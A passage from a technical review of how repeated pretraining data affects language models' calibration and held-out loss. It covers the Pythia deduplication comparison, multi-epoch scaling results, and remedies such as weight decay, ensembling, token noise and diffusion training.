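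Among base models that answered directly, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, however, found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, the effect of size was small. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's ECE was about 0.8 percentage points lower than the smallest model's, but not clearly different from the 14-billion-parameter model's.

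Neither study found that larger models were worse calibrated. If typical amounts of repetition caused serious overconfidence, we might expect larger models to be more overconfident, because they can memorize more text. But larger models often differ in their training data too, so this is only indirect evidence.

### How often do training corpora repeat?

By 2022, developers usually trained language models for one epoch, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open model with 20 billion parameters. Some text still repeats within an epoch, because datasets can contain duplicates and developers often train more heavily on sources they consider high-quality.

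If a source has *U* tokens and supplies a share *w* of a training run of *D* tokens, the number of passes over it is

$$\text{passes} = \frac{wD}{U}$$

Suppose a model trains on 300 billion tokens, with 95% from a web collection of 400 billion tokens and 5% from an encyclopedia of 5 billion. It sees about 70% of the web collection but makes three passes over the encyclopedia. The encyclopedia text repeats even though the run is shorter than one epoch over the combined corpus.

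GPT-3's developers increased the share of high-quality sources in this way. The creators of the Pile, a public corpus of English text, did the same. The GPT-NeoX-20B developers used the Pile without removing duplicates. They also trained for slightly more than one epoch and did not see validation loss worsen after the first.

They noted that the developers of most other large models of the time had either removed duplicates or not described their data well enough to tell. Removing duplicates usually leaves some repetition, since two copies of a news story with different headlines and advertisements may not be similar enough for the software to match.

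For many models, nobody outside the company can work out the number of passes. *Caveat Lector* notes that OpenAI, citing competition, gave no details of how it built GPT-4's dataset. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, which assesses how much the company disclosed about GPT-4, also lists the data's composition as undisclosed. OpenAI did say that it added part of the training set of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to the pretraining data. GPT-4's good calibration can't count as evidence for single-pass training if the number of passes is unknown.

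Much of the other evidence has the same problem. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for the scale of training because developers usually don't publish the details. Kadavath and colleagues' models were trained on 850 billion tokens, but readers can't calculate the number of passes from that total without also knowing the size of each source.

Data repetition is easier to assess for Delphi, a family of open models from 2026. Its developers trained the models on between 1.2 billion and 160 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. The web text came from Nemotron-CC, which contains several trillion tokens, so training probably repeated little of it, apart from any duplicates in the corpus.

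### Pythia and its deduplicated twin

Pythia is the best-documented case of repetition. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained two Pythia models at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one on the Pile and the other on a version without near-duplicate documents.

| Version | Tokens in corpus | Tokens in training | Passes over corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 334 billion | 300 billion | 0.90 |
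| Deduplicated | 207 billion | 300 billion | 1.45 |

Removing near-duplicates shrank the corpus by 38%, so the standard models must have seen a lot of text more than once, even though at first sight only the deduplicated models repeated data. If near-duplicates count as the same text, the Pile contains only about 207 billion distinct tokens. A standard model processed 300 billion, so on average it saw each distinct token at least 1.45 times, the same as a deduplicated model.

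The deduplicated and standard models differ mainly in which text repeats. A deduplicated model saw about 45% of its corpus twice and the rest once. A standard model's repeats were concentrated in documents with many copies, some of which it may have seen far more than twice. Comparing the two therefore can't show what happens when repetition is removed. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) also does not treat this as a clean comparison, because the deduplicated model's second pass brings back the repetition that deduplication removed.

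The second pass was not an exact repeat either. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that the developers joined documents together and cut them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A document could therefore be cut in a different place the second time, or come after a different document. Most of its tokens would still have followed the same nearby words.

Concentrated repeats seem to cause more memorization. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the deduplicated models memorized a smaller share of their training sequences than the standard ones, and suggests that the deduplicated models' extra half-epoch may have offset part of the benefit. Biderman and colleagues found that deduplication did not clearly improve performance and the second epoch did not lower scores on standard benchmarks. These scores mostly measure accuracy,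 so a change in calibration could leave them unaffected.

The Pythia models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested were trained on the standard Pile, and their ECE was still at most 1.6%, so this amount of repetition is compatible with good calibration on new text. It is harder to say whether Pythia would have been better calibrated without the repeats. Comparing it with Delphi, which probably repeated much less data, offers some evidence. The table gives the reduction in log loss from two of the corrections. A larger reduction means that the correction removed more miscalibration.

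| Model | Correcting the top token | Correcting every token separately |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.017% | 0.07% |
| Delphi, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.009% | 0.20% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.044% | 0.11% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion parameters | −0.003% | 0.13% |

Delphi looks better calibrated on the top token, as we would expect if repetition did some harm, but Pythia looks better when the correction covers every token, possibly because Delphi trained on fewer tokens and so had fewer examples of rare ones. The families also differ in their data and training methods, and the differences in calibration are all small. The comparison gives no consistent evidence that repeated text made Pythia less calibrated.

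Pythia's released intermediate versions allow a better test. Its developers saved each model every 1,000 steps, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. The deduplicated models therefore began their second pass near step 98,700 of 143,000, and more than 40 saved versions come from that pass. If repetition harms calibration, the deduplicated models' ECE should start to rise relative to that of the standard models after this point. Biderman and colleagues recommend comparing versions on either side of the boundary to study deduplication, and the same method would work for calibration.

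### GPT-2

OpenAI's original GPT-2, from 2019, may have had far more passes over its training data than Pythia did. OpenAI trained it on WebText, about 40 gigabytes of text or roughly 10 billion tokens, but did not publish the number of epochs. The blog post *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* estimates about 42 passes from a secondary report, and warns that the figure is shaky. If the estimate is right, GPT-2's calibration on new text would be a much harder test of the single-pass explanation than Pythia's, because good calibration would show that a language model can be trained on the same data dozens of times without becoming overconfident.

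In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) trained GPT-2 models for 3,000 steps on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, using five random seeds. Durai measured their calibration at regular intervals on held-out Wikipedia text and on news articles.

| Phase | Steps | ECE on Wikipedia text | ECE on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50–1,500 | 0.49% | 3.3% |
| Middle | 1,550–2,900 | 0.58% | 4.0% |
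| Final | 2,950–3,000 | 0.57% | 4.0% |

In all five runs, the model became more confident but less well calibrated during the middle phase, and its calibration did not recover in the short final phase. Durai concludes that developers should monitor calibration as well as validation loss, because the last version of a model is not always the most reliable.

The pattern resembles the one in Carrell and colleagues' image networks, where ECE began to rise partway through training on repeated images. Durai does not report the number of epochs, the batch size or whether the text repeated. But repetition is likely, because WikiText-2 has only about two million words of training text. Training would avoid a second pass only if each of the 3,000 steps used no more than about 700 words. A GPT-2 sequence can hold 1,024 tokens, so a batch of eight full sequences would mean about ten passes over the data.

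Durai's runs may also have been fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Entropy measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. A GPT-2 model with random weights starts with an entropy of about 10.8, because it spreads its probability almost evenly over about 50,000 tokens. In Durai's runs, entropy averaged only 1.35 in the early phase and 1.30 in the middle one. Such a low early average would be surprising if the model had started from random weights. If Durai started from OpenAI's pretrained weights, the results show how a trained model adapts to a small dataset.

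ECE also rose very little on Wikipedia text, by about 0.1 percentage points, which is much less than the differences among the Pythia models. It rose by 0.7 points on news, but the model was already much less well calibrated there in the early phase. This suggests that the change from Wikipedia to news harmed calibration more than the later training did.

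## What does repeating pretraining data do to a language model's probabilities?

Repeating pretraining text a few times barely changes a language model's held-out log loss, but after enough passes the loss starts to rise. The curve resembles the one Guo and colleagues recorded for an image network, whose probabilities became too extreme while its answers improved. A language model's loss could rise for the same reason, or because the model has become worse at using context. Researchers have measured this loss in detail since 2022 but have hardly measured calibration.

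### Early estimates

The usual rule of thumb is that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four epochs. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which covers more than 400 training runs of models with up to nine billion parameters. In one comparison between two models with 8.7 billion parameters, one made four passes over 44 billion tokens and the other made one pass over 178 billion. The held-out loss of the model trained on repeated data was only 0.5% higher.

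The same study fitted a formula in which each repeat is worth a little less than the one before. If a model makes *R* passes over *U* unique tokens, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss is

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^*}\right)$$

where *R*\* is about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the original corpus in fresh text, and sixteen epochs are worth about 10.5 times. No number of epochs is worth more than 16 times. The formula lets the loss level off but never rise. In runs of 44 epochs the loss did rise partway through training, and the formula's predictions were much too low.

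Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, found much greater harm from a different kind of repetition. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. Usually 90% of those tokens were unique, and the other 10% came from a small pool repeated many times. When the pool was 0.1% of the training tokens and repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did little better than one with 340 million.

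Repeated data did the most damage to the models' ability to copy text. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by giving their models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row, which should make the later copies easy to predict. When repeated data made up only 3% of the training data and was repeated the most harmful number of times, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the same repetition did no more harm than shrinking the model by about 15%.

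### The value and cost of a repeated token

How harmful repetition looks depends on what it is compared with. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* measures whether another epoch is better than stopping, which matters to a developer who has run out of text, and how much worse repeats are than new text, which matters to one who is choosing between corpora.

For the first comparison, let *D* be the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and let *U*_eq be the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass. The average value of a repeated token is

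$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

If four passes over one billion tokens are as good as one pass over 3.4 billion, then the three billion repeated tokens are worth 2.4 billion fresh ones, and η is 2.4/3, or 0.8. On web text, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of a repeated token fell to one half after four or five epochs when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it used 300.

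For the second comparison, the extra loss relative to the same amount of fresh text was approximately

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters. The unit is bits per byte, which is log loss in base 2 divided by the number of bytes in the text. A model with 100 million parameters that makes four passes over a billion tokens has an extra loss of about 0.006. A model three times as large has an extra loss of about 0.018. If the unique text is also three times as large, the extra loss is back to 0.006.

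This explains why studies have disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Larger models do if the corpus stays the same size, but not if it grows in proportion to the model.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, concluded that repeated tokens lose value as the amount of data per parameter increases, the opposite of the trend above. They calculated the value of a repeat from a fitted formula for the loss. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in that formula produces a large error in the estimated value. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* instead compares each repeated run with measured single-epoch runs, which makes its result more convincing, though most of its models had fewer than 400 million parameters.

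Spacing the repeats out over successive epochs was much better than training on each portion of the corpus several times in a row, which raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. After many epochs, held-out loss rose more on code than on books, and in general it rose more for sources whose tokens were more predictable.

### Why can larger corpora be repeated more?

In Yan and colleagues' linear regression with *n* examples, random errors in the training labels leave an excess loss proportional to 1/*n* that more passes cannot remove. A single pass at the best constant learning rate leaves an excess loss proportional to (log *n*)/*n*, which is larger by a factor of about log *n*. Further passes can remove only the difference between these two losses, so the number of useful epochs grows with log *n*.

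The logarithm depends on the learning rate being constant. If the learning rate falls during training, one pass can come within a constant factor of the limit, and the number of useful epochs need not keep growing with the dataset. Since developers of language models usually lower the learning rate, the theory may not explain their results, even though Yan and colleagues saw the same growth in their language models.

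*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* gives a more empirical explanation. As the amount of unique text per parameter increases, the harm from repetition falls quickly, while the benefit of replacing repeats with new text falls more slowly. Repeats therefore keep at least half the value of new text for longer.

### Why a moderate number of repeats can do the most harm

Loss follows a different pattern when only a small part of the corpus is repeated. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) again drew 10% of the training tokens from a repeated pool, but gave larger models more training text, usually in proportion to their size. They varied the number of repeats from none to thousands, shrinking the pool as repeats increased to keep its share of training at 10%. Held-out loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats.

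| Model | Most harmful number of repeats | Size of the repeated pool |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million parameters | About 1,400 | 50,000 tokens |
| 344 million parameters | About 155 | 4.5 million tokens |

With only a few repeats, the pool is large and varied, so training on it is much like training on new text. With thousands of repeats, the pool is so small that the model can memorize it using little of its capacity. Its loss on the pool is then near zero, and further repeats hardly change its weights. Between these extremes, the pool is repeated often enough for the model to memorize it, but is large enough that memorizing it takes up capacity needed for other text.

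Hernandez and colleagues had suspected this, because the harm in their experiments peaked where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. The explanation also fits the table, since a larger model can memorize a larger pool in fewer passes. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a linear regression that could use only some of the relevant inputs, so the effect isn't specific to language models.

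The highest losses were 1% to 4% above those of models trained without repeats. Loss falls slowly as training grows, so even this small difference corresponds to a large difference in computation. The 344-million-parameter model did no better than one trained on unique text with two thirds of the computation.

Hernandez and colleagues' trend implies that as few as two repeats would noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But they trained on a fixed 100 billion tokens, far fewer than models of that size normally use, and they expected the real harm to be smaller.

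### When held-out loss turns upward

When the whole corpus is repeated, held-out loss falls and then rises. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 100 epochs on 75 million tokens. Its held-out loss was lowest, at 4.015, at epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of training. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) varied the model and the corpus separately and found that training loss kept falling after held-out loss had started to rise.

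| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epoch with the lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | 16 |
| Yang and colleagues, larger corpora | 85 million | 10 million to 100 million | 14 falling to 9 |
| Yang and colleagues, larger models | 11 million to 680 million | 100 million | 21 falling to 6 |
| *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* | 127 million to 2 billion | 1 billion | 15 falling to 4 |

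Larger models reached their lowest loss sooner in both studies that varied model size. In the study in the last row, models with fewer than 60 million parameters showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs.

In the second row, the best number of epochs fell as the corpus grew, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger corpora can be repeated more. But each epoch was also longer, and the best stopping point moved from about 1,100 training steps to about 6,900. The larger corpus therefore did support more training, though not ten times as much. The learning rate may explain some of the remaining conflict. Yang and colleagues kept it constant and looked for the lowest point of one long run, whereas *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* used a separate run for each number of epochs and lowered the learning rate towards the end of each run.

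These corpora are tiny for the size of the models. Chen and colleagues had half a unique token per parameter, while the largest Pythia model had about 17, even after removal of near-duplicates. A rough formula fitted to the runs in the last row puts the lowest loss at

$$R_{\text{best}} \approx 4.5\left(\frac{U}{N}\right)^{0.51}$$

For the largest Pythia model, the formula gives about 19 epochs, but the model made only about 1.5 passes on average. The formula comes from much smaller models and evenly repeated text, but the margin is wide. Pythia's good calibration is therefore not evidence of what happens once held-out loss starts to rise.

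### Rising loss with better answers

The closest parallel to the image results comes from a model trained well past this point. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the ones before it, for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. As training continued, they calculated its log loss on the correct and incorrect options in multiple-choice questions.

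After the model began to overfit, log loss rose for both correct and incorrect options. It rose faster for the incorrect ones, so the gap kept widening until the end of training. Ni and colleagues concluded that the model was still getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They suggested that repetition had made it overconfident about some stretches of text, but they did not measure calibration.

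A wider gap does not by itself show that the model has learned anything. Suppose the next token can be the right option, a wrong option or some other word, with logits of 1, 0 and 2. If further training only doubles the logits, the results are as follows:

| | Original logits | Doubled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.09 | 0.02 |
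| Log loss of the right option | 1.41 | 2.14 |
| Log loss of the wrong option | 2.41 | 4.14 |
| Gap | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Both losses rise and the gap doubles, but the ranking stays the same, and a temperature of 2 would undo the whole effect. Overconfidence alone can therefore produce the pattern that Ni and colleagues saw.

Accuracy is better evidence of learning, because rescaling the logits of a single-token answer can't change it. In Ni and colleagues' runs, accuracy often kept improving after held-out loss had begun to rise. The same happened in Guo and colleagues' image network. But with only 0.5 billion unique tokens, the language model's benchmark performance declined at around 192 epochs. When the corpus stayed at one billion tokens, increasing the model from one billion to eight billion parameters also lowered its scores.

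The parallel with images is inexact because Guo and colleagues measured loss and error on the same photographs, whereas benchmark accuracy depends on a few questions and held-out loss depends on every token in ordinary text. A model could become badly overconfident about names, dates or stock phrases without changing its answers to the benchmark questions. But the log loss of the correct answers also rose on the benchmarks, so the difference between the two kinds of text can't explain everything.

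### Does held-out loss still predict ability?

Qin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in July 2026. They trained models on fresh text, repeated text and paraphrases, and plotted benchmark performance against held-out loss. All the models fell on one curve, so two models with the same loss did about equally well whichever kind of text they had been trained on.

Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because one log loss tends to rise and fall with another. Qin and colleagues scored the log loss of the correct answer for mathematics, coding and some factual questions, where the small models were too weak for accuracy to be informative. The accuracy results on five other tests showed the same pattern and are stronger evidence. These tests included HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings that Ni and colleagues also used.

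Qin and colleagues' runs also reached 64 epochs, so the number of repeats doesn't explain the disagreement. A more likely cause is how they chose their models. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the lowest held-out loss, and runs with more repetition needed much stronger weight decay, which limits the growth of the logits. Their loss generally levelled off where Ni and colleagues' rose. Their models were also smaller, with at most 600 million parameters.

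The two results are compatible if held-out loss predicts accuracy only among models that are about equally well calibrated. Tuning for low loss would remove the most overconfident models, so the remaining differences in loss would mostly reflect differences in accuracy. An untuned model late in a long run could be more accurate than an earlier version and still have a higher loss. But Qin and colleagues did not measure calibration either, so this remains a conjecture.

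### How much of the rise is overconfidence?

The answer requires splitting the log loss. If *P* stands for the true probabilities of the next token, and *q* and *c(q)* are again the model's probabilities and the frequencies that follow them, the expected log loss is

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H(P)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P\,\|\,c(q)\bigr)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(c(q)\,\|\,q\bigr)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

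Here *H(P)* is the entropy of the true probabilities, and missing information is the loss from treating contexts alike when their true probabilities differ. Berta and colleagues estimate the refinement error, which is the sum of the first two terms. No correction to the model's outputs can reduce it.

The three weather forecasters from the first section show why the total alone is not enough.

| Forecaster | Irreducible | Missing information | Calibration error | Log loss |
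|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.67 |
| True probabilities | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Overconfident | 0.47 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

The base-rate and overconfident forecasters have similar losses for opposite reasons. The same could be true of two language models, or of one model at two points in training.

The irreducible part is constant for a fixed source of held-out text, so a rise in loss must come from the other two parts. Memorization can increase both. Suppose a model has memorized one continuation for each context and always gives its top token a probability of 0.99. In half the contexts that token does follow 99% of the time, but in the other half it follows only 50% of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.745 in every context, to match how often the token is right overall, would remove about three quarters of the avoidable loss. The remaining quarter comes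 from missing information, because the model's output no longer shows which contexts are uncertain.

Temperature scaling offers a simple test. A researcher would take saved versions of a model from before and after the lowest point of the held-out loss, choose the best temperature for each on half of the held-out documents, and measure the loss on the other half. The share of the rise that disappears is

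$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{late}}(T_{\text{late}}) - L_{\text{low}}(T_{\text{low}})}{L_{\text{late}}(1) - L_{\text{low}}(1)}$$

Suppose the loss rises from 4.00 to 4.60 at a temperature of 1, but only from 3.98 to 4.18 at the best temperatures. Temperature scaling then reduces the rise from 0.60 to 0.20, removing two thirds of it. If the loss at the best temperatures kept falling instead, the whole rise would be due to overconfidence.

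Researchers can also check for overconfidence without fitting a temperature. Guo and colleagues' derivation of temperature scaling implies that, at the best temperature, average log loss equals the average entropy of the model's predictions. If the loss is higher than the entropy at a temperature of 1, the best temperature is above 1, and the model is overconfident in this sense. If the loss rose further above the entropy during repeated training, that would be a warning sign.

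Fitting a single temperature can leave errors uncorrected when they cancel out, as in the earlier "cat" and "dog" example, so the remaining loss may still contain calibration error.

In *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020), adjusting a temperature on held-out data throughout training also kept classifiers from overfitting, as measured by held-out log loss, even when the models were far larger than their training sets. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reports that raising the temperature of the language model Qwen3-1.7B lowered its perplexity (*e* to the power of the log loss) by 27%. That model had been trained further after pretraining, so its overconfidence may not have come from repeated text.

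Repetition seems to affect both parts of the loss. In Ni and colleagues' results, loss rose while accuracy improved, which suggests overconfidence. Hernandez and colleagues' copying test suggests missing information, because at the most harmful number of repeats, showing a model more copies of the paragraph did not lower its loss. Temperature scaling can't restore a model's ability to use earlier text.

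Log loss is not very sensitive to moderate miscalibration, so calibration could worsen somewhat even if training for four epochs raises the loss only slightly. At a loss of 2.4 per token, a 0.5% increase would be enough to account for a rise in ECE of nearly eight percentage points. Nothing suggests that the effect is this large, but the loss alone can't rule it out.

No published study appears to have tracked ECE or the best temperature across epochs of repeated pretraining text. Durai's GPT-2 runs come close, but the number of epochs is unknown and the runs may have started from a pretrained model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that ECE fell during pretraining on text from artificial grammars, but did not compare fresh with repeated text.

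*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) reports that tuning both the temperature and the way dropout worked at test time reduced a model's perplexity from 58.3 to 55.7 on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. Log loss fell by about 0.05, or 1%, and an unknown part of that came from the temperature. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) has the most direct comparison of ECE after different numbers of epochs, but it covers fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

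## Can regularization prevent the harm from repeated data?

Regularization prevents much of the rise in held-out loss that comes with repeated data, but it does not make repeated text as good as new text. Regularization is any change to training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, and weight decay is the most common example. Many of the experiments on repeated text used little weight decay, and Yang and colleagues used none. The harm they measured could therefore come from repetition itself or from repetition with too little weight decay.

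### Weight decay

The usual weight decay in language-model pretraining, 0.1, is far too low for heavily repeated data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text to see how low the held-out loss could go with unlimited computation. At the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs. The researchers then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together.

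| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. A curve fitted to the four sizes levels off at 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model at the usual weight decay. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43. That estimate relies on extrapolating to an infinitely large model, but the usual method would still need 2.09 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained. Even with strong weight decay, the best number of epochs was only 8 or 16, so there was still a limit to useful repetition.

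Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, isolated the effect of weight decay by changing it from 0.1 to 1.0 and keeping the other training settings the same. They trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and treated the harm from repetition as a penalty on top of the loss expected from the same amount of fresh text. In its simplest form, the penalty is

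$$P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* found that the same combination of passes *R*, parameters *N* and unique tokens *U* predicted the extra loss. The stronger weight decay reduced the coefficient *P* by about 70%, so a model could make about 3.3 times as many extra passes for the same penalty. A more detailed version of the formula fitted the results better. In that version, each extra pass did more harm than the one before, even with strong weight decay.

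Strong weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget in single-pass training, as we would expect if fresh data leave little overfitting to prevent. It helped when data were repeated, lowering perplexity from 23.4 to 22.9 in models with 350 million parameters trained for six passes over 250 million tokens. With about three times as much computation, and the model size and number of epochs that the formula recommended for each setting, perplexity was 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 without it.

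Weak regularization therefore explains a large part of the harm in these experiments, but some of it remains even with strong weight decay.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Kim and colleagues averaged the logits of models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to bring the loss below 3.43, the projected limit for a single model of any size.

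Large ensembles did better when Kim and colleagues trained each member for about twice as many epochs as the best single model and with half its weight decay, which made the members overfit more. They project a loss of 3.17 if both the size and the number of models could grow without limit. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss. It would need 3.75 times as much text to match an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters.

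Averaging helps because the models make different mistakes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give an exact formula for the improvement. If *K* models have predictions *q*₁ to *q_K*, and averaging their logits gives the prediction *q̄*, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(q_k) - L(\bar q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\bar q\,\|\,q_k\bigr)$$

The left side is the average loss of the ensemble's members minus the ensemble's loss. The right side measures how far the members disagree with the ensemble. The right side is never negative, so the ensemble's loss is never higher than its members' average loss, and averaging helps most when the members disagree most.

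Repetition seems to increase this disagreement. Yang and colleagues trained 20 language models for 40 epochs on 20 million tokens. The part of the loss that averaging could remove stayed nearly constant for the first 1,000 steps (between six and seven epochs), then grew about tenfold. By contrast, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that when small models trained on more text, the disagreement between them changed little after an early phase.

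Yang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model trained on squared error. The expected error of an ensemble is

$$\text{error}(K) = \text{shared error} + \frac{\text{individual error}}{K}$$

The shared error includes mistakes that every model in the ensemble makes because they all learned from the same limited data. The individual error depends on each model's random starting point. When the model has as many parameters as training examples, the individual error keeps growing late in training, while the shared error stays bounded. Averaging suppresses the individual error, so the ensemble can train for longer before its loss rises, but adding more models cannot remove the shared error.

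In one comparison on 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four language models with 85 million parameters each had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than a single model of twice the width (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The single model had as many parameters as the four combined, so training it took about as much compute. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of averaging, because none of the models used weight decay and larger models overfit sooner. But Kim and colleagues' ensembles also beat single models with carefully tuned weight decay.

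### Adding noise to the text

Another remedy is to change the text each time it repeats. Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, while the model still had to predict the original text. This lowered the best held-out loss from 4.015 at epoch 16 to 3.841 at epoch 28. Masking the same share of tokens lowered it only to 3.910. The best combination of methods, which included predicting some text from right to left, reached 3.805. Every run still eventually overfitted. Their weight decay was only 0.033, so the noise may partly have made up for weak regularization.

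*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (Shin and Kim, 2026) measures how much of the late rise in loss this kind of noise prevents. Shin and Kim trained 336-million-parameter models for about 22 epochs on small collections of web text, again replacing 15% of the tokens.

| Web text | Rise in loss without noise | Rise in loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 2.46 | 1.60 |
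| Japanese | 2.81 | 1.76 |

The lowest loss of each run improved by no more than 0.1. When training lasted two epochs, noise raised the loss by 0.06 on both collections because there was not yet any overfitting for it to reduce.

The cost arises because the model can't be sure that the text it sees is genuine. In a simple artificial language where each token depends only on the previous one, the best prediction during noisy training is

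$$Q = \alpha P + (1-\alpha)\pi$$

Here α is the probability that the previous token is genuine, *P* is the true distribution of the next token after it, and π is the overall frequency of each token. If α is 0.85, a rare token that is certain to come next gets a probability of only about 0.85, so the model would be underconfident on clean text. The effect is smaller on real text because a random token often doesn't fit its context. Shin and Kim calculated that the average weight on π was at most 0.06. Noise could therefore offset the overconfidence caused by memorization or make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

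Noise did not stop the models from memorizing. In the artificial language, models trained with noise reproduced more of their training passages word for word than models trained without it, even though noise cut the late rise in held-out loss by about 60% in the cases where it helped. A model can apparently memorize text without getting much worse at predicting new text.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, found that repeated data mainly harmed predictions of uncertain tokens. They continued pretraining existing models on a small set of mathematical text. Held-out loss on predictable tokens stayed near zero, while loss on the least predictable quarter of tokens fell and then rose. This is consistent with a model memorizing one of several plausible continuations and becoming overconfident in it. Hiding only predictable tokens in the input, and hiding more of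 them as training went on, kept performance improving for longer than weight decay or ordinary dropout did. Kim and colleagues also found that weight decay did not help in continued pretraining, so its benefits may be limited to models trained from scratch.

### Diffusion training

Masked diffusion training varies the text even more. It hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. There are 2ᴸ ways to mask a passage of *L* tokens, so the model rarely trains on the same masked version twice.

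Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model with one billion parameters for 480 epochs on one billion tokens. It reached 56% accuracy on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU, compared with 41% and 29% for an autoregressive model, and had not clearly stopped improving. Diffusion models can still overfit. In other runs of up to 1,000 epochs, held-out loss eventually rose when the dataset was small enough and the model large enough. Ni and colleagues also estimate that diffusion models need more than 100 times as much training computation as autoregressive models to reach their best performance.

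Ni and colleagues found that adding masking or dropout to autoregressive training narrowed the gap but did not close it. Weak weight decay may explain much of the remaining gap. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of model at 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens.

| Model | Loss with weight decay of 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
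|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Masked diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The last column shows that most of the original difference disappeared. It doesn't show that the autoregressive model was better, because the figures for diffusion are upper bounds on its log loss. Xu and colleagues did not repeat Ni and colleagues' larger runs, so diffusion may still have an advantage in accuracy there. They also found a small benefit from adding masking to strong weight decay. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter autoregressive model on masked as well as clean text lowered its loss from 3.347 to 3.317.

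A model can also combine the two kinds of training. In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained models with 470 million parameters on a total of 32 billion tokens, repeating the text up to 128 times. Purely autoregressive models began to overfit at about 32 repetitions. At 128 repetitions, a model trained on both objectives learned quickly without overfitting, and it can still generate text one token at a time like any autoregressive model.

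### Would temperature scaling be enough?

None of these studies of repeated text appears to have tested whether its remedy improves calibration. They measured held-out loss and benchmark accuracy, and a lower loss alone does not show better calibration.

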